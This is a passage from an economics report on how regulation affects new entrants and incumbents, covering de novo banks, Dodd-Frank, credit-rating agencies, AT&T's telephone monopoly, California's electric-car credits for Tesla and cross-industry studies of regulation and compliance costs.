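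McCord and colleagues see a larger possible role for regulation in the lack of new banks. They note that the model, taken literally, predicts almost no new banks even if the economy fully recovers. Banks' net interest income was also higher than in the recovery from the 1981–82 recession, when many more people started banks. In 2009 the FDIC extended the period of closer supervision for new banks from three years to seven. A survey of community banks found that the median compliance staff rose from one person to two after Dodd-Frank. Yet small banks' running costs, which include compliance staff, had not risen relative to their assets, and McCord and colleagues say it is unclear whether compliance costs were causing the lack of entry.

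The low-rate explanation faced a test when the Federal Reserve later raised interest rates above 5 per cent to fight inflation. Community banks' income rose, but only nine new banks opened in 2023. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, attribute the long decline mainly to technology. A town without a local bank used to be an opportunity for a founder, but a distant bank can now serve it through an app. In their model, a large cut in both regulation and the capital a new bank needs would add between five and 13 banks a year (the article gives both figures), compared with an average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006.

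Their measure of regulation is crude because it counts pages in the Federal Register, where the government publishes rules for every industry. Their measure of technology, national spending on computers and software, mostly rises over time, so it may also reflect other long-term trends. Still, new banks did not return when interest rates rose, which weakens Adams and Gramlich's explanation but does little to restore R Street's.

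Regulators are now trying to encourage new banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency received 40 applications in 18 months, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months* (2026). Reosti's *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens* (2026) counted seven openings in 2026 by mid-September. That is an improvement on recent years, but Sanneh's *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back* (2026) reports research suggesting that even sharp deregulation would not restore pre-crisis numbers.

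### What compliance cost the smallest banks

Compliance can burden small banks without closing them. The FDIC's *Regulatory Change and Community Banks* (2020) lists 157 rules and programmes that affected community banks between 2008 and 2019, an average of one every 28 days. Even those that helped banks took staff time to read. The FDIC cites an estimate that hiring an extra half-time employee would lower the return on assets of a typical bank with less than $50 million in assets by 0.14 percentage points. For a bank with $40 million in assets, that is $56,000 a year.

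Mortgage rules seem to have led many of the smallest lenders to cut back. Federal agencies issued 36 substantial rules on home mortgages and their administration between 2008 and 2019. Community banks as a group kept lending, but more than half of those with under $1 million in mortgages cut their holdings by at least 5 per cent a year between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 11 per cent of all community banks. Some may have cut their holdings for other reasons, such as selling more of their loans, but the pattern fits a fixed compliance cost that is worth paying only if a bank does enough mortgage business.

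Other changes favoured small banks. In 2011 the FDIC began to base deposit insurance charges on a bank's total assets minus its capital, instead of on its domestic deposits. This shifted costs to large banks, which borrow more from sources other than domestic deposits. Total charges for banks with less than $10 billion in assets fell by a third in one quarter. R Street's figure for compliance costs excludes such savings and covers the whole Act, so it does not show what small banks paid.

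### Size thresholds and Silicon Valley Bank

Several of Dodd-Frank's main requirements applied only to banks above a size threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised some of the thresholds. The Act required stress tests, in which a bank calculates whether it could survive a severe recession, only of banks with more than $10 billion in assets. R Street also says that community banks faced the same regulatory framework as the largest banks, and gives stress tests as an example, but the bank in its example had $500 million in assets and never had to run one.

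| Requirement | Threshold in 2010 | Threshold after 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests run by the bank | $10 billion | $250 billion |
| Stricter Federal Reserve standards | $50 billion | $250 billion, or $100 billion if the Federal Reserve chooses |
| Supervision by the consumer finance agency | $10 billion | Unchanged |

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had wanted this change. In 2015, when it had about $40 billion in assets, its chief executive urged Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold. The bank grew to about $211 billion by the end of 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day, as customers were trying to withdraw another $100 billion.

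The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr, partly blamed the looser rules that followed the 2018 law. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold more assets it could quickly turn into cash, and at the end of 2022 it would have been about 9 per cent short of the requirement. The review also found that supervisors had become less assertive. They had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced its managers to fix them.

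Defenders of the 2018 law reply that stricter rules would not have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test assumed falling interest rates, so it would have missed the main danger. The bank could have made up a 9 per cent shortfall and still not survived losing most of its deposits in two days. The higher threshold may have made the failure more likely, but the evidence is stronger that bad management and timid supervision were causes.

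Weak rules can concentrate a market too. In March 2023, many frightened depositors moved their money to the largest banks. In May, regulators sold First Republic, which had failed in the same panic, to JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank.

Policymakers are again moving to raise the thresholds at which stricter bank rules apply. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve plans to raise the size at which tougher standards begin. A Senate bill described in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) would support indexing thresholds, so that they rise automatically instead of catching more banks as prices and the economy grow. *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) names two large firms, American Express and Deutsche Bank's American business, among those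 that could gain most. Higher thresholds also raise the size at which a bank has a reason to stop growing.

### Rating agencies that the law recognised

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set new rules for how much capital brokers must hold against losses. Brokers could hold less capital against highly rated bonds. To stop brokers from relying on lenient or bogus agencies, the SEC accepted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It immediately recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

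Any other agency had to ask the SEC's staff for a letter saying they would not object if brokers used its ratings. The SEC had published no definition of a recognised agency and set no deadline for an answer. Its staff mainly considered whether large investors already relied on the agency's ratings. But investors had little reason to use an agency whose ratings did not count under the rules, which made it hard for a newcomer to gain recognition.

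The barrier grew as other regulators adopted the SEC's list for money-market funds, pension funds and insurers. A borrower who wanted to sell bonds to these investors needed a rating from a recognised agency, even if the investors learned nothing new from it. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued that the agencies were in effect selling "regulatory licenses". In the 25 years after creating the list, the SEC recognised only four more agencies, and by the end of 2000 mergers had left only the original three.

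The SEC recognised rating agencies for their reputation rather than their accuracy, which favoured the agencies that investors already knew. The big three rated Enron a safe investment until days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, had lowered Enron's rating to junk about a month earlier, but the SEC did not recognise Egan-Jones until 2007. One good call does not prove that an agency is better, but the SEC could have compared the agencies by testing their past accuracy.

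There is little evidence that the agencies obtained the 1975 rule by lobbying, and the SEC had an honest reason to restrict the list of recognized agencies. S&P and Moody's already dominated the business before the rule. The recognition system is better evidence that careless licensing can protect incumbents than that incumbents had captured the SEC.

### Who paid for the ratings

Credit-rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began to charge the issuer, the company or government whose bonds they were rating. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying, and issuers needed ratings to sell their bonds. The change gave the agencies a reason to please the issuers they rated.

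Moody's switched from charging investors to charging issuers several years before S&P did, which allowed the accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie to measure the effect. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had the strongest incentive to rate generously.

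For decades, agencies' concern for their reputations limited the problem. Thousands of companies issued ordinary bonds, so an agency could offend one of them without losing much business. But a few investment banks arranged most mortgage securities, which are claims on the repayments from a pool of home loans. These banks paid high fees and could take all their business to another agency. They could also adjust a security until it just qualified for the top rating. According to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

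Fees do not explain all of this, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. Many investors with their own money at stake made the same mistake. But an agency that corrected its model before its competitors did would have lost business to them.

More competition among agencies can make this worse. Suppose every agency is honest but makes random errors with a standard deviation of one grade, and an issuer gets a rating from each and publishes only the highest. The published rating is right on average with one agency, but it is too high by an average of 0.56 of a grade with two, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. A law requiring third-party testing of AI models would create the same problem if developers could collect several results and publish the best.

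Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied bond ratings as Fitch won business from Moody's and S&P. Where Fitch gained more business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Letting in more assessors reduces their market power, but it does not make them more reliable if the company being assessed still chooses its assessor.

### The reforms of 2006 and 2010

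In 2006 Congress replaced the staff letters with formal registration. An agency that had been in business for three years could apply, and the SEC had 90 days to approve the application or begin proceedings to refuse it. Most applicants also needed statements from at least ten large investors who had used their ratings for three years, so they still had to win large customers before they could register. By 2008 the SEC had registered ten agencies, including Egan-Jones.

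The newcomers took few customers from the big three, whose share of outstanding ratings fell from about 97 per cent around 2010 to about 95 per cent a decade later. Shares of roughly 50 per cent for S&P, 32 for Moody's and 13 for Fitch give an HHI of about 3,700, twice the level that counts as highly concentrated. Smaller agencies did better in some specialised markets, such as securities backed by commercial property loans.

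Dodd-Frank went further in 2010 and required federal agencies to remove ratings from their own rules. This reduced the legal advantage of a recognised rating, but much of the demand remained because many investment funds' guidelines name the big three and investors like to compare bonds on a familiar scale. State insurance regulators, whom the Act did not bind, also kept using ratings. After more than thirty years of protection, lowering the barrier to entry changed this market much less than the end of route licensing changed the airline industry.

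The Act gave the SEC a new office to inspect the agencies every year, but it left issuers free to choose and pay them. The Senate had voted 64 to 35 for an amendment from Senator Al Franken under which a board would have assigned an agency to each new mortgage security or similar product. Issuers would still have paid, but they could not have shopped for a good rating. The agencies opposed the plan, and House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a requirement that the SEC study the problem. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never adopted such a system.

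This could be corrosive capture, since the industry opposed a stronger rule and got a weaker one, but only if the agencies' lobbying caused the change and the public lost by it. The plan did have a weakness, because an agency that gets its work from a board has less reason to do it well unless the board can measure and reward accuracy. Measuring the accuracy of a bond rating can take years, because most bonds do not default and those that do often default long after the agency has collected its fee.

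## Telephones and electric cars: rules that kept competitors out and rules that let them in

New credit-rating agencies have been able to register with the SEC since 2006, but most customers stayed with the big three. Newcomers to the American telephone business had a more basic problem, because a telephone is useless unless it connects to the network other people use. For most of the twentieth century, that network belonged to American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System. Regulators helped AT&T keep competitors off the network for decades before regulators and the courts forced the company to let competitors connect. California later opened part of the car market with a rule that led established carmakers to pay newcomers for building electric cars.

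### Vail's bargain

Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and for almost two decades nearly anyone could start a telephone company. In *Universal Service*, Mueller (1997) describes how Bell competed with independent companies in thousands of cities. The rival systems did not connect, so a business that wanted to reach everyone in town had to rent two telephones. The Merchants Association of New York complained in 1905 that a second system meant "either half service or a double price".

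The independents replied that customers got far more for their money. In 1898 a business in Indianapolis paid $72 a year to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a second telephone company arrived, the business paid $94 a year for both systems and could reach 21,000. Its yearly cost per subscriber fell from about 3 cents to less than half a cent, though some of those subscribers would surely have bought telephones from Bell eventually.

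Theodore Vail, who returned to AT&T as president in 1907, wanted one company to run the whole telephone system. He argued that a telephone's value "increases with the number of connections", so splitting customers between two systems made both worse. Earlier managers had opposed regulation, but Vail accepted it and wanted protection from competitors in return. Mises Wire's *The Telephone, Political Entrepreneurship, and Theodore M. Vail*, from an institute hostile to most regulation, quotes him as saying in 1910 that if the state was going to control telephone companies, "there should also be state protection". He reasoned that a company serving unprofitable places should not lose its profitable customers to rivals that served only those customers.

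AT&T bought many of the independent telephone companies until the Justice Department threatened to sue. In 1913 AT&T promised to stop, and to connect the remaining independents to its long-distance lines. The promise slowed its purchases only briefly. According to the online History of Computer Communications, the attorney general decided in 1914 that competing local systems could still merge. From 1917 AT&T could buy competitors if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. In 1921 Congress made mergers even easier.

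Vail openly sought protection from competitors and largely got it. A charge of regulatory capture also requires harm to the public, which is harder to show because many business customers also wanted a single system. But regulators could have joined the systems without merging the companies, by requiring each company to carry the other's calls. Vail called this confiscation because small companies would share the benefits of a network that Bell had built. Mueller's history partly supports his objection. Companies that could not connect to each other had raced to sign up customers and extend their lines, and this race built much of the national network. A duty to connect might have slowed that growth in 1895, but this was a weaker argument by 1910, when much of the network already existed.

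### A cup on the mouthpiece

AT&T also controlled what customers could attach to their telephones. Its tariff, the published terms of service, banned any device that AT&T had not supplied. The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. Tran (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, reports that customers were using about 40,000 of them in 1950, roughly one for every 900 Bell telephones. AT&T told these customers to remove the cup and warned that it might cut off their service. Some distributors stopped selling the device.

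Tran shows that the small manufacturer started the case by complaining to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in December 1948. The popular version of the story, in which AT&T sued the manufacturer, is wrong. AT&T argued that anyone in the country might get a call from a Hush-A-Phone user and hear distorted speech. The FCC held hearings in 1950 but did not decide until December 1955. It found that the cup gave callers some privacy and did no physical harm to the network, but it upheld the ban because the cup made speech slightly harder to understand.

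A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1956. The judges noted that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". AT&T then changed its tariff as little as it could, still banning every device that made an electrical connection and requiring proof that other devices were harmless.

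Peter Temin, an economic historian, describes AT&T's arguments about harm to the network as tenuous and says the FCC accepted them eagerly in the 1940s and 1950s. This could be regulatory capture, but McCarty's point about honest regulators may also apply, because AT&T's engineers knew far more about the network than the FCC did.

### Free patents and a closed market

Meanwhile, the Justice Department had tried to open the market for telephone equipment. In 1949 it sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs' research, lobbied on AT&T's behalf. The attorney general asked the company to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and AT&T offered to license its patents.

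The consent decree of January 1956 closely followed that offer. AT&T had to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone and stay out of every industry except telecommunications, but it kept Western Electric. A congressional subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit". The outcome is fairly good evidence of corrosive capture, because the company lobbied for a weaker remedy and got one, although defence officials had their own reasons for wanting Bell kept intact.

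In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found that even the weaker remedy produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, and compared this with citations of non-Bell patents that had the same age, technology class and number of earlier citations. A 2017 draft of the paper put the increase in citations at 17 per cent over the first five years. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of the sale price, which does not sound prohibitive, so small companies may have gained more because they no longer had to negotiate with Bell.

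About 42 per cent of the freed patents concerned telephone and telegraph equipment, but the draft found no increase in follow-on innovation in that field. Manufacturers could now copy Bell's designs but had almost nobody to sell to, because Bell's local telephone companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

### Permission to connect

Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, sold 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. The device linked a telephone to a two-way radio so a caller could talk to someone in a truck or on an oil field. The operator placed the telephone handset in a cradle, with no wired connection to the network. AT&T still banned the device, and Carter brought an antitrust suit, which the court referred to the FCC.

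By then the FCC's staff wanted AT&T to explain exactly how such a device would damage the network. AT&T answered that it could not be responsible for the system unless it controlled every part, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), the FCC rejected both arguments. It struck down the whole ban because the ban covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. Telephone companies could still set reasonable technical standards and block devices that did real damage.

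AT&T used this freedom to write new conditions. Its next tariff let customers attach their own equipment, except for devices that controlled the network, which the telephone company had to supply. The FCC noted that these included the ordinary dial telephone. Customers also had to connect their equipment through a protective unit rented from the telephone company. In 1972 the FCC and state regulators began to consider direct connection, and in the late 1970s a registration system replaced the protective units. Companies that had never dealt with AT&T could now have their telephones, answering machines and modems tested against published standards, register them with the FCC and sell them to anyone with a standard telephone socket.

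Registration was a form of pre-market approval, and it let competitors in by replacing a test that AT&T controlled with one that any competent manufacturer could pass.

Long-distance service opened more slowly. In 1963 a small company that became MCI asked the FCC for permission to run a microwave radio link between Chicago and St. Louis and lease private lines to businesses. AT&T objected that MCI would take the cheap, busy routes and leave AT&T with the expensive ones, as Vail had argued in 1910. The objection had some merit because regulators were using long-distance revenue to keep local service cheap. The FCC approved the link in 1969 by four votes to three, and two years later it opened private lines to other companies.

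MCI then began to offer ordinary long-distance calls. The FCC ordered it to stop in 1975, but an appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977. Permission was still not enough, because MCI's customers could reach most people only through AT&T's local lines. An airline that won a route, by contrast, could fly it without a competitor's help.

### The break-up of 1984

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, accusing it of refusing to connect competitors' long-distance lines and equipment, and of directing its local companies to buy from Western Electric. Bell then had more than 85 per cent of local service, 85 per cent of long-distance service and 82 per cent of the equipment market (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022, *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*).

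The case ended in a settlement that split off AT&T's local companies in January 1984 and grouped them into seven regional ones. These had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines and could not manufacture equipment. They no longer had a reason to favour Western Electric, whose share of their purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to about 55 per cent ten years later. Its contribution to the HHI of that market therefore fell from about 8,100 points to about 3,000.

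Watzinger and Schnitzer also measured the effect on innovation. They compared patenting by American inventors in the narrow fields of technology where Bell had been active before the lawsuit with patenting in closely related fields where it had not. Both groups followed the same trend from 1970 until the settlement in 1982. After that, patenting rose by 19 per cent more in Bell's fields, or about 1,065 extra patents a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 31 per cent, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

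Many people had feared that the breakup would harm Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor. Bell's successors filed an estimated 107 fewer patents a year than an intact Bell would have, a loss equal to 24 per cent of Bell's yearly average from 1970 to 1981. But they produced more of the patents that other inventors cited most. Companies with no earlier patents accounted for 37 per cent of the total increase in patenting, and about half came from companies already working in the same field. Many potential competitors therefore already had the skills but had lacked a way to reach customers.

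### How California's credits work

In 1990 California's air regulator ordered the seven largest carmakers in the state to start selling cars with no exhaust emissions. These had to make up 2 per cent of their sales in 1998 and 10 per cent by 2003. Smaller companies were exempt at first. A company that fell short could buy credits from one that had more than it needed, so it did not matter which company built the cars. About ten other states later adopted the rule.

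For models from 2018 to 2025, an electric car earned

credits = 0.01 × range in miles + 0.5,

up to a maximum of four. A car with a range of 250 miles in the official test therefore earned three credits. In 2020 each carmaker needed credits equal to 9.5 per cent of its sales in the state. Suppose an established company sold 100,000 petrol cars and no electric ones, and ignore a provision that let plug-in hybrids cover part of the requirement. The company needed 9,500 credits. It could have earned them by building about 3,170 electric cars.

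If a start-up instead sold 4,000 of these electric cars, it would earn 12,000 credits, need only 380 of them, and could sell 9,500 to the established company. At an invented price of $2,000 per credit, the start-up would receive $19 million, or $4,750 per car it sold, and the established company would pay $190 per car it sold. Unlike the rules that Salop and Scheffman described, this one raised the dominant firms' costs and gave the money to a rival.

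The credits rewarded performance only as well as the regulator measured it. Before 2018, a car that could refuel quickly could earn extra credits. Tesla demonstrated a machine that swapped batteries, and some of its cars briefly earned seven credits each, although hardly any customers swapped a battery. California then tightened the test.

### What the credits did for Tesla

Tesla sold its first car in 2008. It earned money from California's credits and from similar credits under other states' and federal rules, and its accounts report the total. By 2020 that total also included payments from carmakers in Europe.

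| Year | Revenue | Credit sales | Credits as share of revenue | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $117 million | $3 million | 2% | −$154 million |
| 2011 | $204 million | $3 million | 1% | −$254 million |
| 2012 | $413 million | $40 million | 10% | −$396 million |
| 2013 | $2.0 billion | $194 million | 10% | −$74 million |
| 2020 | $31.5 billion | $1.6 billion | 5% | +$721 million |

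Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million, in early 2013, when it sold $68 million of zero-emission credits. A credit costs almost nothing to produce once the company has built the car, so nearly all of the income from credits was profit. Without them, Tesla would have lost money that quarter and in 2020, its first profitable year.

The credits mattered less when Tesla was smallest. From 2010 to 2012 they brought in $46 million, while the company lost $805 million. Investors covered most of the losses, with help from a $465 million federal loan. Tesla's profit in early 2013 probably made it easier to raise more money. The share price then rose sharply, and within weeks Tesla had sold about $1 billion of shares and bonds and repaid the loan.

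### How the carmakers fought the rule

The large carmakers opposed the rule from the start, and in 1996 California dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002. In return, the carmakers agreed to build a limited number of demonstration cars. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler later sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate fuel economy, and in 2002 a judge blocked the rule. The companies ended the case in 2003 after California let them meet more of the requirement with hybrids and a small number of fuel-cell cars.

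This looks like corrosive capture, but California also had a good reason to retreat. In 1995 a panel of battery experts had told the state that affordable batteries would not be ready by 1998. Carmakers later disagreed about California's rules. When the first Trump administration revoked the state's power to set its own standards in 2019, General Motors and Toyota supported the federal government, while Ford and Honda made a deal with California. Tesla, which profited from strict rules, lobbied for them.

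In June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution of Congress that cancelled federal permission for California's next rule, which would have required 35 per cent of new cars to be electric or plug-in hybrid from the 2026 model year, and 100 per cent by 2035. The main carmakers' association had lobbied for the cancellation. California and ten other states sued the same day. In July Congress also cut the federal fine for missing fuel-economy standards to zero. Carmakers had bought federal credits to avoid that fine, so the credits lost their value to buyers.

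Tesla's income from credits fell from $2.8 billion in 2024 to about $2.0 billion in 2025, a drop it could absorb. Rivian, a younger electric carmaker that was still losing money, cut its forecast of 2025 credit sales from about $300 million to $160 million. A rule that pays for performance helps newcomers only while they can count on it lasting, and established companies can keep fighting it for decades.

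### Whether technology would have opened these markets anyway

Microwave radio let a small company like MCI build a long-distance line without laying cable across several states. Cheaper electronics likewise let small companies make telephones and modems. On this view, these technologies were bound to end AT&T's monopoly, and the regulators only took credit for it.

The Hush-A-Phone is a clear counterexample, because it was a cup that needed no new technology, and AT&T still kept it off most telephones for decades. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, and Watzinger and Schnitzer report that AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared customers would make fewer calls if a machine might record them. The 1956 decree is stronger evidence, because it gave companies free technology in many industries at once, and they built on it only where Bell did not control access to customers.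 Equipment makers needed Bell to be required to connect their devices to its network as well as to license its technology.

Watzinger and Schnitzer's comparison also answers much of the objection that general progress in electronics caused the rise in patents, since such progress should have raised patenting in neighbouring fields too. The study cannot fully exclude the possibility that digital switching favoured Bell's own fields just after 1982. But Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase, of about 15 per cent, in oil technology after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, long before digital switching.

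Technology explains more of what happened to electric cars. California's rule produced few of them in the 1990s, when batteries were heavy and expensive. Tesla's first model ran on thousands of small lithium-ion cells of the kind already used in laptops. Later, Chinese factories and subsidies did much to make batteries cheap. Electric cars would very likely have arrived without California's credits. It is less certain that a start-up would have sold them in large numbers, because established carmakers could have waited until batteries were cheap. No study discussed here compares Tesla with a similar company that had no credits to sell, so the case that the credits mattered rests mainly on their timing and the size of the payments in 2013.

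## Studies that compare many industries

Tesla's history cannot show how often rules help newcomers. Someone who wants to argue that regulation protects large firms can likewise cite the 1962 drug amendments and leave out nuclear power. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing many industries at once, or by closely measuring a single effect of a rule. Comparing many industries makes it harder to select evidence that favors one side, but it requires cruder measures of regulation.

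### Counting the restrictions in federal rules

Earlier researchers measured regulation by counting pages. Several recent studies use RegData, a database from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. RegData covers the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains all the federal regulations in force. A program counts words and phrases such as "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required" in each part of the Code. It then estimates the probability that the part concerns a given industry. An industry's score for a year is the sum, over all parts of the Code, of

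restrictions in the part × probability that the part concerns the industry.

A part with 200 restrictions and a 90 per cent chance of concerning mining therefore adds 180 to mining's score.

RegData's scores look plausible in some ways. Waste management scores more than ten times as high as courier services, and the score for banking and finance jumps after the Dodd-Frank Act. But a "must" that requires a large clinical trial counts the same as one that requires a label. The count even rises when a regulator writes that small firms are "not required" to file a report. Colliard adds in *Why longer regulations aren't necessarily more complex* that detail can make a rule more precise and match it more closely to the risk. RegData also leaves out state rules and court decisions.

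### Do more rules mean fewer new firms?

New workplaces made up 13.7 per cent of all American workplaces in 1980 but only 11.7 per cent just before the recession of 2008. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, tested whether federal regulation had caused this decline, and expected to find that it had played a large part. They matched RegData scores for 75 industries from 1999 to 2013 with Census Bureau figures on new workplaces and jobs, to see whether the start-up rate fell more in industries where regulation grew faster. Their method allowed for lasting differences between industries and for events, such as recessions, that affected every industry in the same year.

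The estimated effect of regulation was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result held when Goldschlag and Tabarrok allowed two years for rules to take effect, and when they counted the regulation of an industry's suppliers and customers. They also found that the rate at which jobs moved between workplaces had fallen in about 73 per cent of industries, including growing ones. Regulation varied so much between industries that they thought it unlikely to explain such a widespread decline.

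Bailey and Thomas (2015), in *Regulating Away Competition*, used a similar method and reached the opposite conclusion. They divided the economy more finely, into 215 industries, and covered 1998 to 2011. When regulation of an industry increased by 10 per cent, the number of new firms fell by 0.5 per cent and hiring fell by 0.9 per cent. The number of firms that closed did not change significantly. Bailey and Thomas concluded that regulation benefits incumbents because it deters newcomers without putting existing firms out of business.

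They also suggested that large firms cope better with regulation, but their evidence for this is weak. The estimated fall in new firms was 0.4 per cent among small firms and 0.6 per cent among large ones. Only the small-firm estimate was statistically significant, but this does not show that large firms suffered less, because the large-firm estimate was much less precise.

Both studies count workplaces rather than firms, so a new branch of a supermarket chain counts as much as a new independent shop. Goldschlag and Tabarrok report a correlation of 0.95 between the rates for new workplaces and new firms across the whole economy. The two rates could still diverge in an industry where chains are expanding.

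In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism* (2020), Chambers, McLaughlin (who helped to create RegData) and Sherouse applied both methods to five versions of the data. They traced the differing results to how each pair of researchers had measured entry. Bailey and Thomas counted newcomers, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok used newcomers as a share of existing workplaces.

Suppose two industries each have 1,000 firms, but one gets 40 new firms a year and the other gets 100. Bailey and Thomas's method assumes that a new rule deters the same proportion of new firms in both, so if the rule deters 10 per cent, the industries lose 4 and 10 new firms. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's method assumes that the start-up rate falls by the same number of percentage points in both, so if it falls by one point, each industry loses 10. Chambers and colleagues find the assumption of equal proportions more reasonable.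 If they are right, Goldschlag and Tabarrok's method could miss a real effect.

But the new calculations also show that Bailey and Thomas's result depends heavily on the version of the data. A 10 per cent increase in regulation went with anything from 4 per cent fewer new workplaces to 0.5 per cent more, and the effect was statistically significant in only two of the five versions. Chambers and colleagues then built another model, in which regulation accounted for most of the decline in the start-up rate. They derived that model by assuming that Bailey and Thomas were right, so it does not independently confirm their result.

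The two original findings are more compatible than they look. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of 10 per cent more regulation on the start-up rate runs from −0.13 to +0.26 percentage points. Bailey and Thomas's estimate corresponds to a fall of about 0.05 points, well inside that range.

Bailey and Thomas's effect is also too small to explain the long decline in the start-up rate. The RegData scores grew by an average of 3.3 per cent a year. At that pace, regulation would have grown by about 140 per cent between 1980 and 2007, which by their estimate would have reduced the number of new firms by about 4 per cent. The start-up rate fell by 15 per cent. Regulation may therefore deter some new firms without being the main reason for the decline.

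None of this work separates cause from effect cleanly. Beata Javorcik, an economist who commented on Goldschlag and Tabarrok's paper, pointed out that regulators may target fast-growing industries they had previously ignored. New rules would then appear where many firms were starting up, which could hide any harm the rules caused. Another commentator, Andreas Madestam, objected that new technology can change both the need for regulation and the number of jobs.

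A minor result in Goldschlag and Tabarrok's paper bears more directly on entrenchment. Job creation at firms with at least 500 employees was higher when regulation increased, while smaller firms showed no clear change. Goldschlag and Tabarrok took this as further evidence that regulation had not slowed the economy, but it is also consistent with regulation helping large firms grow. It could also be chance, since they tested many combinations. *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2022) found a similar pattern with newer data. A 10 per cent increase in restrictions was associated with 0.5 per cent fewer firms of every size, but employment fell only among small firms, by 0.6 per cent.

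*The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), by Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, tests whether firms enter an industry when its profits are high and leave when they are low, as they should. Philippon explains in *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration* (National Bureau of Economic Research) that they measured expected profits with Tobin's q, the market value of an industry's firms divided by the book value of their assets. From the 1960s to the late 1990s, the number of firms tended to grow in industries with a high q, but the relationship then disappeared.

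Gutiérrez and Philippon concluded that lobbying and regulation explained the change better than growing advantages of scale did. Regulation held back small firms relative to large ones, especially in industries that spent heavily on lobbying. This finding is closer to Stigler's theory than the other studies' findings are, because it connects the harm to political influence. But industries with large, profitable firms can also afford more lobbying, so the lobbying may be a result of concentration as well as a cause. Tobin's q has also become harder to interpret, because book values leave out much of what companies spend on software and research. A high q may now reflect those missing assets instead of an opportunity for newcomers.

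### Who pays most for compliance

The usual argument about fixed costs implies that the smallest firms spend the largest share of their money on compliance. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, tested this by estimating how much of a firm's wage bill goes to compliance work. They used government data on workers' occupations at individual workplaces and descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. For example, a firm might pay $10 million in wages, including $100,000 to a compliance officer and a total of $400,000 to engineers who spend a tenth of their time on compliance. Its compliance share would be ($100,000 + $40,000) / $10 million, or 1.4 per cent.

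Between 2002 and 2014 the average share was 1.34 to 3.33 per cent, depending on how broadly compliance work is defined. In 2014 that share amounted to $239 billion. The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* reports a similar estimate from Joseph Kalmenovitz, based on the hours firms spent on federal forms. From 1980 to 2020 this paperwork took the equivalent of 3.2 per cent of all working hours in an average year.

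In the final version of their study, which came out in April 2026, Trebbi and colleagues found that the share of the wage bill spent on compliance peaks in firms with around 500 employees. Their share is 47 per cent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than that of the largest. The largest firms' share is therefore about 25 per cent higher than the smallest firms' (1.47 divided by 1.18 is about 1.25).

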